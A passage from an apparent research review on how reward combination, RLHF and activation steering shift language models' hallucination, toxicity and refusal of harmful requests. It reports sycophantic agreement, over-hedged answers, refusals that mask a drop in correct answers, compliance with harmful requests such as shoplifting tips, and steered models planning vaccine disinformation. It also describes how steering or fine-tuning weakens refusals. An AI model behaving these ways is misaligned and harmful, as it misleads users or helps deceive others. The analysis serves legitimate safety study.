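2. If η is small, e^(η·s(y)) is approximately 1 + η·s(y). After rescaling, the new probability is approximately p(y) · [1 + η·(s(y) − s̄)], where s̄ is the average score. Replies that score above average become more probable, and the rest become less so.
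3. The new average of r is the sum of r(y) times these new probabilities. It equals the old average, r̄, plus η · (average of r·s − r̄·s̄).
4. The expression in brackets is the definition of the covariance between r and s.

The result, averaged over prompts, is

change in r̄ ≈ η · Cov(r, s)

For a weighted sum of factuality and clean wording, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(f, s) = w_f · Var(f) + w_h · Cov(f, h)

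The variance can't be negative, so factuality can fall only if correct replies are more likely than others to be offensive, which makes Cov(f, h) negative, and clean wording has enough weight for the covariance term to outweigh the variance term. PPO and GRPO limit how far each update can go, so their updates aren't ideal. Lu and Jiang prove that improvement is still guaranteed if the limit removes only a small part of the gradient.

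### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model answers a hostile user's question with these probabilities:

| Reply | Probability | Factuality f | Clean wording h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clean | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and offensive | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| False and polite | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| False and offensive | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Half the replies are correct and half are clean, so each reward has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. Only a tenth are both correct and clean, so the covariance between the two rewards is 0.1 − 0.5 · 0.5 = −0.15.

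With equal weights, the covariance of each reward with the combined score is 0.5 · 0.25 − 0.5 · 0.15 = 0.05. This is positive, so both rewards rise even though their covariance with each other is negative.

If clean wording has a weight of 0.7 and factuality a weight of 0.3, the covariance of factuality with the score is 0.3 · 0.25 − 0.7 · 0.15 = −0.03, so factuality falls. The covariance of clean wording with the score is 0.7 · 0.25 − 0.3 · 0.15 = 0.13, so clean wording rises. Factuality rises only when its weight is above 0.375.

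The law describes only a small first step. To see what happens later, one can multiply each starting probability by e^(k·s) for larger values of k and rescale:

| k | Correct | Clean | Both correct and clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 47% | 63% | 16% |
| 2 | 46% | 74% | 23% |
| 4 | 50% | 89% | 41% |
| 5 | 55% | 94% | 50% |
| 10 | 83% | 99.7% | 83% |

Factuality falls at first because polite falsehoods, which score 0.7, become more common relative to correct insults, which score 0.3. It recovers because correct, non-toxic replies score highest, at 1.0, and eventually replace both.

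Since k corresponds to 1/β, a strong KL penalty could leave the model in the dip in factuality. At β = 0.5, the best policy is the one at k = 2, which is less factual than the original model. At β = 0.2, it is the one at k = 5, which is more factual and less toxic than the original.

The recovery also depends on how often the model already writes the correct and clean reply. If that reply starts at 0.1% instead of 10%, with the difference split between the correct insult and the polite falsehood, only 13% of replies are correct at k = 5. In that case, a developer might do better to start with supervised fine-tuning on some correct and clean replies.

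Removing both the correct, clean reply and the false, offensive one leaves only a correct but offensive reply and a false but clean one, at 50% each. Any increase in the share of clean replies then lowers the share of correct replies by the same amount. With the same unequal weights, the share of correct replies falls to 12% at k = 5 and keeps falling. With equal weights, the two replies score the same, so their shares stay at 50%.

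Refusals can hide this conflict. Suppose the first reply in the example is a refusal, which the tests score as both true and clean. This doesn't change the figures for either reward, so at k = 5 the developer still sees factuality rise from 50% to 55% and clean wording from 50% to 94%. But half the replies are now refusals, and the share of replies that actually answer the question correctly has fallen from 40% to 6%.

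### What happened in real training

Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining rewards, including fixed weights, an adjustable penalty and MGDA. Their main test used competition maths problems and three rewards. Accuracy required the right answer, clarity required visible steps and a marked final answer, and conciseness required a reply shorter than the running average. They define interference as one reward falling clearly below its peak while another improves.

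By this definition, 19 of 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was always the reward that fell. Eighteen of the 19 used one of two small Qwen2.5 models. A Qwen3 model of similar size usually improved on all three rewards under the same training, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. Among the larger models, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B also fell, from 67% to 51%, whereas Qwen3-8B kept improving.

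Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse without any competing goal, so Lu and Jiang trained the smaller Qwen2.5 base model on accuracy alone. It reached 53.5% accuracy with replies averaging 505 tokens, compared with 35.9% and 113 tokens when it was trained on all three rewards with equal weights. The conciseness reward probably led the model to skip steps it needed to reach the right answer.

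The more sophisticated methods also had problems. On the same model, MGDA's accuracy fell 42 percentage points from its peak. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the adjustable penalty had a conciseness limit of 0.85, but the model ended at 0.58. This fits Agnihotri's complaint about weakly satisfied limits.

The covariance law predicted some declines but not others. On IFEval, the helpfulness reward, which was just a word count, covaried negatively with the combined score on 42% of training prompts, and the reward fell slightly. But on maths, accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance was negative on almost no prompts. In a programming test, the share of working programs fell from 56.5% to 42.4% even though the average covariance was positive.

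Lu and Jiang attribute these failures to the law covering only a single update. This can't be the whole explanation, because a long series of ideal small updates with positive covariance should still raise the reward. Real updates must differ from the ideal ones in some important way, perhaps because all prompts share the same parameters, so an update that helps on one prompt can harm performance on another. The law therefore helps explain how a conflict can arise, but developers can't rely on it to detect one.

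### Raising the weight of a neglected reward

Lu and Jiang also propose a remedy called COVER. For each prompt, it samples several replies and measures the covariance between each reward and how strongly the update pushes on each reply. It then averages this covariance over prompts and recent batches. If the average for a reward falls below a target, COVER raises that reward's weight in proportion to the shortfall. It never lowers a weight directly, although a reward's share of the total shrinks when another weight goes up.

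With its highest target, COVER raised the final maths accuracy of the small Qwen2.5 base model from 35.8% to 43.5%, though its answers were somewhat less concise. In the programming test, it reduced the drop in working programs from 14 to 9 percentage points. But it did not prevent a sudden collapse when Lu and Jiang trained a model to summarise news articles. The summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 with or without COVER.

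COVER's sensitivity to covariance contributed little to its best result on maths. The covariance never reached the target, so the weight on accuracy rose at every step, to 74% of the total. A schedule that raised the weight steadily might have done equally well. Lu and Jiang did compare COVER with fixed weights on IFEval, where it followed instructions slightly better than fixed weights set to its own averages (71.4% versus 67.6%) but was somewhat less helpful as measured by word count.

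The run most relevant to toxicity used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The harmlessness reward came from a toxicity classifier, and the other two rewards were for length and conciseness. The model scored 0.999 for harmlessness both before and after training. Lu and Jiang point out that the classifier detects toxic language, not compliance with unsafe requests. COVER kept raising the weight on harmlessness, from 0.33 to 2.25, because it doesn't distinguish a score that is already near its maximum from one that the other rewards are keeping low.

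Training on a score that hardly varies also can't lower another score much. Suppose that 1% of a model's replies are offensive, half of all replies are correct, and every offensive reply is correct, which is the worst case for factuality. The covariance between the two rewards is only −0.005. The toxicity reward would need more than 50 times the weight of the factuality reward before factuality began to fall. For a model that is rarely rude, a toxicity reward is thus unlikely to increase hallucination through this covariance. The risk is greater on hostile prompts, where offensive replies are more common.

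### Which rewards the studies paired

| Study | Rewards trained together | Factuality | Offensive wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Helpfulness and harm | Not separately | Part of a general harm score |
| Li and colleagues | Helpfulness and harm | Not separately | Part of a general harm score |
| Wu and colleagues, first experiment | Toxicity only | No | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues, second experiment | Relevance, factuality and completeness | Yes | No |
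| Lu and Jiang, maths | Accuracy, clarity and conciseness | Correct answers only | No |
| Lu and Jiang, news summaries | Coverage, "faithfulness" and conciseness | No | No |
| Lu and Jiang, PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxicity, length and conciseness | No | Yes |

None of these experiments trained a model on factuality and toxicity together. The "faithfulness" reward for news summaries measures how much of a summary's wording also appears, in the same order, in a reference summary, and a four-token fragment can score well. It doesn't check the summary against the article, so it doesn't measure factuality.

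Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could combine fact-checking and toxicity detection in their framework, but they tested the two on different models and tasks. A conflict between relevance and factuality, or between helpfulness and avoiding harm, doesn't imply that factuality conflicts with non-toxic wording.

The covariance law suggests a first test of the missing pair that takes little compute and can be run before any training. A researcher could sample several replies to each of a few thousand prompts, score every reply for truth and for avoiding offensive wording, and calculate the covariance between the two scores. If it is zero or positive, no choice of positive weights should make either reward fall in the first small update. If it is negative, its size shows how unequal the weights can be before one of the rewards falls.

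## What training on general human preferences does to both failures

Many dialogue models learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a single reward model trained on people's general preferences, with no separate score for truthfulness or toxicity. Truthfulness and toxicity affect the reward only as far as the raters noticed and cared about them, so this training can reduce hallucination, toxic output, both or neither.

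### Four small models

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li and colleagues tested models before, during and after this kind of training. They used Meta's Llama-7B and three open research models from the Pythia family, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The training data were about 100,000 comparisons from a set Anthropic collected to make assistants helpful and harmless. The researchers first gave each model supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies, then trained one copy with PPO and another with DPO.

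Toxicity hardly changed. When the models completed about 1,200 sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic text, expected maximum toxicity rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning and fell slightly after PPO or DPO. The net change was probably within the margin of error. The result was the same with harmless openings and with an instruction to be rude.

To explain this, Li and colleagues ran the training data through Perspective, which rated 5.7% of the preferred replies and 8.6% of the rejected ones as toxic. Supervised fine-tuning therefore trained the models to imitate some toxic replies. PPO and DPO had only a weak contrast to learn from, because pairs favouring the non-toxic reply outnumbered those favouring the toxic one by only about three in every 100 pairs.

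Truthfulness fell by 25% on average, as measured by accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, which covers only popular misconceptions. This figure is probably relative, because Li and colleagues also report a 31% improvement on a test of moral judgment for a drop in errors from 56.8% to about 39%. A relative fall of 25% would take a model from 40% correct to 30%, for example.

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of this fall, so the study doesn't clearly count against reinforcement learning. The models learned to imitate replies written by a language model, and some of those replies presumably contained errors. Li and colleagues also estimated how much each training example contributed to the changes. For Pythia-6.9B, a few examples seem to account for most of the effect of supervised fine-tuning on truthfulness. The researchers suggest removing such examples, but only retraining without them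 could confirm the estimate.

The test may also have been too hard for models of this size, which had to repeat the correct option from a list of four or five. One question was whether more people are alive today or have died in the past. The model wrote the number of the correct option, followed by a sentence that says the opposite. An error like that may come from miscopying the option rather than from having learned something false.

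The largest change was in agreement with stereotypes, which rose by 150%. The researchers showed the models 1,152 derogatory statements about groups of people and asked whether they agreed. The share of "yes" answers rose from less than 40% to more than 80%, again mostly because of supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues suggest that the comparisons about helpfulness taught the models to agree with the user, a tendency known as sycophancy, but they did not test this.

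A simpler explanation is that the models learned to say "yes" more often, whatever the question. The right answer is always "no" on the stereotype test and always "yes" on the moral judgment test, which asks whether the action in each of 983 descriptions of wrong actions is wrong. A model that said "yes" more often would do worse on stereotypes and better on morality, as the four models did. If each test also included statements with the opposite right answer, the results would distinguish this habit from a real change in attitude.

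### Similar data and larger models

Li and colleagues expected larger models to show the same trends, but Anthropic's own experiment suggests otherwise, at least for truthfulness. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained models with up to 52 billion parameters on comparisons of this kind. The training improved the large models' accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, and the improvement grew with model size.

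Model size is one possible reason for the difference. On a range of standard tests of knowledge and language, given without solved examples in the prompt, RLHF made Anthropic's small models worse and its large ones better. Bai and colleagues warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions. They also note that the replies people compared came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited large models better.

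The studies also differed in their training steps. Li and colleagues first trained their models to imitate preferred replies, and this step caused most of the damage in their study. Anthropic first taught its model to behave as if its prompt always contained examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies, then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning alone. No experiment here varied model size and the supervised step separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

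Anthropic told raters that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to choose the more helpful and honest reply, which probably helped as well. Still, Bai and colleagues did not expect RLHF to be the best way to make a model honest. Their results on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, support this caution. It was the only one of their standard tests on which the large models did worse after training, so learning to reject popular misconceptions evidently doesn't guarantee better recall of facts.

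To collect data on harmlessness, Anthropic asked people to provoke the model and mark the more harmful of two replies. A harmful reply could be an insult or help with a bank robbery, so the results mix toxic output with harmful compliance. By this measure, a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was much easier to provoke than one also trained on harmlessness comparisons. The version of Sparrow trained only on preferences had a similar weakness.

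A test of sentences about racial and religious groups comes closer to measuring toxic wording. After RLHF, the model wrote more favourably about all the groups. But the classifier used to score them gave almost the lowest possible score to a polite sentence about an atheist sceptical of religious dogma, so it measured something other than offensiveness. Anthropic's experiment is therefore good evidence that RLHF can make a large model more truthful on one test and less harmful in general, but it doesn't give a separate figure for toxic output.

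### InstructGPT: truthfulness improved more than toxicity

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements of both failures at each stage of training for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example replies and rank its models' replies. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on the written replies, trained a reward model on the rankings, and used PPO to raise the fine-tuned model's reward score. For the final version, it mixed in training on GPT-3's original web text, because PPO alone had weakened some of the model's other abilities.

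The table gives results for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. Toxicity is the average Perspective score for continuations of 5,000 sentence openings. The last two columns come from the version of TruthfulQA in which the model writes its own answers.

| Training | Toxicity, no instruction | Toxicity, told to be respectful | Toxicity, told to be offensive | True answers | True and informative answers |
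|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| PPO | 0.228 | 0.205 | 0.427 | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| PPO with web text (InstructGPT) | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 | 71.2% | 68.9% |

Without an instruction to be polite and respectful, InstructGPT was much more truthful than GPT-3 but just as toxic. Both failures were rarer than in GPT-3 only when the prompt included that instruction. Human raters who judged continuations of 1,729 openings found the same pattern.

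When told to be as offensive as possible, InstructGPT was considerably more toxic than GPT-3. Its toxicity scores under the respectful and offensive instructions differed by 0.204, about four times GPT-3's difference of 0.052. Training seems to have taught the model to follow instructions rather than to avoid insults. This also explains why it complied with a harmful request for shoplifting tips. Ouyang and colleagues attribute that behaviour to their decision to put helpfulness first in the training data.

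The supervised model is the least toxic when given no instruction, but this is not necessarily a success. Raters found that its continuations fit the openings worst, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it wrote very short or broken text.

On truthfulness, the contrast between the stages is the reverse of what Li and colleagues found. Supervised fine-tuning greatly increased the share of true answers, but hardly any of the additional true answers were informative. PPO raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 27% to 75%. This is fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning on general preferences can itself reduce false answers. The comparison isn't perfect, because PPO started from a model trained with two supervised passes through the data, while the supervised model in the table had 16.

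The size of the improvement is also uncertain because the figures come from automatic graders. Ouyang and colleagues describe the gain in human evaluations as "small but significant" and elsewhere say InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

They also mention an exception, the smallest InstructGPT (1.3 billion parameters), which gave slightly fewer true answers than GPT-3 of the same size (29.7% compared with 31.2%). Their detailed results point to the added web text as the cause, rather than RLHF itself. That text contains the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for, and the same model reached 54.6% when trained with PPO alone. Even with the web text, more of its answers were both true and informative than GPT-3's (28.5% compared with 19.3%). Small size therefore can't be the whole explanation for the decline that Li and colleagues observed.

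InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising, where the reply should contain only information from the input. The rate was 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3, with all three model sizes combined.

After training, InstructGPT still hallucinated in response to some questions with false premises. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it cited unnamed experts who believe that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that few of their training prompts contained false premises, so the model never learned to challenge them.

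InstructGPT could also be too cautious. It answered that nobody can accurately predict what happens to a pumpkin when someone fires a cannonball at it. The researchers had told raters to value admissions of uncertainty, and the reward model probably learned to give hedged answers higher scores even when the answer is obvious.

### GPT-4 and comparisons between versions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports improvements on both failures, but mostly by comparing GPT-4 with an earlier model. GPT-4 wrote toxic continuations for 0.73% of the openings in *RealToxicityPrompts*, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. On OpenAI's internal, deliberately difficult tests of factual accuracy, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5.

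An outside test, *DecodingTrust* (2023), likewise found a large difference between model generations. Given harmless sentence openings, Curie, a version of GPT-3 without RLHF, had a 26% probability of producing toxic text, compared with about 1% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's higher figure for GPT-3.5 may reflect a different choice of openings.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, let alone the effect of rewarding truth or non-toxic wording. GPT-3.5 had already gone through RLHF, and GPT-4 differed from it in initial training as well as fine-tuning. If training against toxicity had made GPT-4 wrong on three more questions in 100, while better initial training had made it right on 22 more, OpenAI would still have measured a gain of 19 points and a fall in toxicity. The results would not have revealed the conflict between the two goals. A new version could also get worse on both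 measures for reasons unrelated to either reward.

To isolate each reward's effect, developers would have to train four copies of the same starting model: one with a factuality reward, one with a toxicity reward, one with both, and one with neither. They could then check whether adding the toxicity reward changes the rate of false statements, and whether it does so only alongside the factuality reward.

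In the report's one comparison of the same model before and after fine-tuning, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before RLHF and much better afterwards. This fits the results for InstructGPT and Anthropic's large models. However, OpenAI did not check whether its RLHF data included TruthfulQA questions, which could have inflated the improvement.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Answers to which it gave a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. After fine-tuning, confidence and accuracy matched much less well. A model can therefore reject more misconceptions and still become worse at signalling which answers are doubtful. This matters for abstention, because a model can't decline at the right moments if its confidence doesn't reflect how likely it is to be wrong.

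OpenAI supplemented general preferences with a reward aimed at safety. It used GPT-4 itself to classify each reply against written criteria as, for example, a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe answer. OpenAI then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In one example, an early version refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later one suggested duty-free shops and discount websites.

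According to OpenAI, GPT-4 complied with requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. The additional reward was aimed at this compliance and at the refusal of harmless requests, so it may have had little to do with the fall in toxic continuations.

### When people prefer the agreeable reply

Preference training can reduce toxicity and still increase hallucination if raters like agreeable replies more than accurate ones. Suppose a user writes that cracking your knuckles surely causes arthritis. The model is initially equally likely to agree warmly or to correct the user kindly, and raters prefer the agreeable reply 60% of the time.

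Under the usual formula for reward models, a 60% preference corresponds to a difference in reward of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 0.1, the policy that maximises the training objective multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58. It then agrees with the user about 98% of the time, although raters preferred the agreeable reply only 60% of the time, and its toxicity does not change.

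Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, tested a reward of this kind based on social approval. They trained a small Llama model on about 400,000 Reddit comments to predict which comments do well in votes. A comment counted as successful if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. This reward model was right 71% of the time. They then used PPO to train six language models with its predictions as the reward, once with prompts from ordinary chats and once with Reddit conversations.

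| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity, chat prompts | Toxicity, Reddit prompts | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA, chat prompts | TruthfulQA, Reddit prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.070 | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.068 | 0.038 | 0.078 | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.093 | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.028 | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
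| Pythia-1B | 0.071 | 0.053 | 0.037 | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.057 | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

Higher TruthfulQA scores (closer to zero) are better. With chat prompts, five of the six models became less toxic and all six became less truthful. Scott and Roberts conclude that the conflict comes from the reward itself, because social media tend to reward something other than strict accuracy. They rule out a general loss of knowledge because scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by at most one percentage point with these prompts.

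The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The TruthfulQA scores look like log probabilities, since they are clearly not shares of correct answers. If so, they could fall simply because training changed the models' phrasing. The study also lacks a control run with an unrelated reward, which would show how much of the change comes from PPO on chat prompts in general.

The results with Reddit prompts contradict the paper's summary that factuality declined in every condition. The three Pythia models scored better on TruthfulQA and became less toxic, while the other three models got worse on both measures. With the same reward, the two goals conflicted on the other set of prompts but not on the Reddit prompts.

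However, the improvement in the Pythia models may not be real. After training on Reddit prompts, the 70-million- and 1-billion-parameter versions had nearly the same TruthfulQA score (−5.435 and −5.436) and an identical score on a test of stereotypes. Such close matches would be surprising in models of such different sizes. Both may have collapsed into a similar way of writing, or the published figures may contain an error.

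Sycophancy doesn't seem to explain the loss of truthfulness with chat prompts. Scott and Roberts found that five of the six models echoed users' opinions less, although the change was not statistically significant. Truthfulness may have fallen because popular comments are confident or funny rather than careful.

Making the reward model more accurate didn't help either. When Scott and Roberts also gave the model each comment's Reddit community and posting time, it predicted votes 3% to 4% better. But training Falcon-1B on this reward raised its toxicity score from 0.058 to 0.100 and its sycophancy score from 0.482 to 0.593. Training on the original reward had lowered them to 0.041 and 0.383. Scott and Roberts think the additional information let the reward model rely on the habits of particular communities, which are useless for judging a reply in an ordinary conversation.

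## Whether making a model more truthful makes it less safe

General preference training changes many behaviors at once, so it can't show whether making a model more truthful itself makes it less safe. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, tested this more directly by making a model more truthful and checking whether it still refused harmful requests. They concluded that greater factual accuracy often weakens refusal. They didn't use reinforcement learning, and they measured compliance with harmful requests rather than toxic wording.

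### Steering toward truthful answers

The main experiment used steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes, without changing its parameters. Researchers look for a pattern in this activity that distinguishes true statements from false ones, then shift the activity toward the pattern for true statements. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 studies, describes inference-time intervention (ITI), which does this at selected attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Another method, TruthX, uses a separately learned representation of truth.

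Mahmoud and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct toward truthful answers and then gave it harmful prompts from the AdvBench test set. The minus signs in the table show only the direction of the steering.

| Steering strength | Correct on TruthfulQA | Unsafe answers on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

At a steering strength of −2, the model got about ten more of TruthfulQA's 817 questions right and gave about seven more unsafe answers to roughly 500 prompts. Differences this small could be due to chance. At −5, both changes are far too large to be chance, so the evidence for a trade-off comes from strong steering.

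The TruthfulQA scores are surprisingly low, given that Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, got 47.3% on a multiple-choice version in another of the paper's experiments. The steering experiment may have used stricter scoring. Or Llama may have made mistakes with the answer format, in which case part of the gain could come from better formatting.

Some of the unsafe answers also look harmless. In one of the paper's examples of a successful attack, the user requested a tutorial on starting a fire that spreads "quickly and safely", and a model steered with ITI described a campfire in a fire pit and advised the user to watch it. Other answers are clearly harmful. A model steered with TruthX planned an article making false claims about a vaccine, so steering a model toward truth evidently doesn't stop it from helping a user deceive others.

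Mahmoud and colleagues report the same trend for ITI on three sizes of Llama 2 Chat:

| Unsafe answers after steering | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 26.0% | 8.9% | 20.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 13.7% | 23.6% | 8.3% |

They list no rates for the unsteered models here, but in *DSCD*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured rates between 0% and 5% on AdvBench for the 7B model, depending on the judge. ITI therefore probably made that model less safe. Size had no consistent effect, since the 13B model was the safest of the three on one test and the least safe on the other.

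### General damage and greater willingness

Pushing a model strongly toward truthfulness can change much more than its truthfulness. Huang reports that ITI raised the share of LLaMA-7B's answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%, but also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its perplexity by about 28%.

Replies from Mahmoud and colleagues' steered Llama show signs of such damage. One begins "I'm't excited to talk about", which looks like a refusal and an acceptance run together, and another begins "I'm'd be happy to help you with that". *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) points out that signs of refusal typically appear in the first few tokens. Garbling the opening may therefore be enough to prevent a refusal.

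Another of Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggests that general damage to a model can make it unsafe. A fine-tuning method called SaLoRA cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on five-option commonsense questions from 75% to 21%, about the level of guessing, and raised its share of unsafe answers on AdvBench from 0.2% to 52%. But damage doesn't always have this effect. SaLoRA also reduced Llama to guessing on the commonsense questions, yet only 1.4% of Llama's answers were unsafe.

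Steering toward goals unrelated to truth weakens refusals too. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct to comply with ordinary requests cut its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 86% to 30%. Steering models to write JSON, a data format, also lowered refusal rates, though by less. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) links changes in safety to interference with refusal, and finds that steering also made models refuse harmless requests more often.

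If steering a model toward JSON makes it refuse less often, then fewer refusals after steering toward truth don't show that truthfulness is the cause. Huang recommends steering equally hard in a random direction as a control. If that produced nearly as many unsafe answers as steering toward truth, the strength of the steering would be the likely cause.

A method can also raise a truthfulness score by making the model more willing to answer. Huang describes this result for DoLa, which compares the predictions of a model's final layer with those of an earlier one. On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the share of LLaMA-33B's answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%. The gain came from informativeness, as the share of informative answers rose from 69.0% to 92.4% while the share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. If the same willingness to answer carries over to harmful requests,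 the model will refuse fewer of them, and a researcher who looks only at the combined score will wrongly attribute the change to greater truthfulness.

### Attention heads involved in both

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that the trade-off arises because some attention heads carry both hallucination and refusal signals, so suppressing these heads to reduce hallucination also weakens refusal.

The hallucination heads were found by giving the model 800 TruthfulQA items, each with one correct and one incorrect option, and estimating how much each attention head influenced the choice. The refusal heads were found the same way, using 157 harmful prompts with a refusal and a compliant reply as the two options. Some heads mattered in both tests.

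But in both tests, the model was told to answer only "A" or "B". Attention heads that process the options and select a letter would matter in both, even if they had nothing to do with truth or refusal. A third set of questions in the same format, such as which of two numbers is larger, would show how much of the overlap comes from the format.

The paper also describes the effect in two incompatible ways. According to its abstract, improving truthfulness weakens refusal, but according to its conclusion, suppressing refusal-related information reduces truthfulness and increases hallucination. The two goals conflict in the first description but decline together in the second.

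*H-Neurons* (2025) supports the idea of shared components but finds the opposite effect on safety. It identifies individual neurons associated with hallucination. Strengthening their signals generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give in to a sceptical user and carry out harmful instructions, while weakening them made all four less likely. The paper proposes that the cause is "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user even when the model shouldn't. On this view, the invented description of Storyhouse and the fraudulent email to pensioners come from the same tendency, and reducing it would help with both.

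*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-tested this and confirmed part of it. The selected neurons did predict hallucination, and suppressing them changed accuracy more than suppressing random neurons. But they were only representatives of larger groups with similar activity, and no neuron was selected on all three question sets. The re-test therefore doesn't support the idea that a few specific neurons uniquely encode hallucination.

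The two accounts could both be right, because a model can hallucinate less in different ways. If it learns to challenge a false premise or admit ignorance, it may also refuse more readily. But there is no obvious reason for its refusals to change if it learns to choose a true answer over a popular misconception. Huang adds that even a large overlap between two behaviours inside a model doesn't determine how strongly they affect each other, or whether the effect is the same in both directions.

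### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a remedy, which they tested on ordinary supervised fine-tuning:

1. They find the heads that matter for both hallucination and refusal.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, breaks the activity of these heads into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature has a single meaning.
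3. They keep the features linked to refusal and discard any also linked to hallucination. The remaining ones span what they call the refusal subspace.
4. At each training step, they remove the part of the gradient that lies in this subspace.

The last step has a simple formula:

g⊥ = g − Π(g)

Here g is the gradient, Π(g) is its projection onto the refusal subspace, and g⊥ is the update that remains after subtracting that projection. Suppose g is (3, 4) and the refusal subspace is the first axis. Then Π(g) is (3, 0) and g⊥ is (0, 4), so the update has no component in the refusal subspace and leaves refusal unchanged. If the whole gradient lay in the refusal subspace, g⊥ would be zero, and the model couldn't learn the task without changing its refusals.

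The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on commonsense questions. The average covers seven tests of commonsense, reasoning and similar skills. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

| Fine-tuning | Average score | Unsafe, AdvBench | Unsafe, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Plain | 68.7% (paper: 56.2%) | 9.2% | 9.9% |
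| LoRA | 76.4% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| With refusal projection | 75.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The preprint reports an average of 56.15% for plain fine-tuning and claims that the remedy adds about 19 points. But the seven scores it lists for plain fine-tuning average 68.7%, so the gain is about 6 points. The same table reports an average of 39.0% for SaLoRA, but its seven scores average 54.8%.

LoRA is the fairer comparison because the remedy apparently uses it too. Compared with LoRA, the remedy lowered accuracy by 1.3 points and prevented about 12 unsafe answers on AdvBench. The benefit was much larger when the researchers added harmful instructions paired with harmful replies to the training data, one for every ten existing examples. The model then gave unsafe answers to 4% of AdvBench prompts, compared with 55% for LoRA alone and 40% when the researchers protected randomly chosen features. This is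 good evidence that the chosen features matter for refusal.

It is weaker evidence about hallucination, since the seven tests don't measure it. For that, the paper has TruthfulQA results for Qwen2.5-7B, this time on a multiple-choice version:

| Fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B | Correct on TruthfulQA | Unsafe, AdvBench | Unsafe, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| LoRA | 43.8% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
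| With refusal projection | 49.3% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| LoRA, harmful examples added | 36.3% | 14.0% | 30.0% |
| With refusal projection, harmful examples added | 50.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% |

These results don't fit a trade-off between truthfulness and safety. LoRA fine-tuning made Qwen less truthful and less safe, and harmful training examples made both declines worse. With the projection, the model was slightly more truthful than before fine-tuning and almost as safe. Protecting refusals went together with protecting truthfulness in these experiments, which the paper's conclusion suggests but its abstract doesn't.

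### Suppressing a "hallucination layer"

Dong and colleagues tested the opposite possibility, that suppressing hallucination makes a model safer. Their method, DSCD, changes how a model chooses each token and needs no training. It relies on being able to read a next-token prediction from any layer of the network, not just the last.

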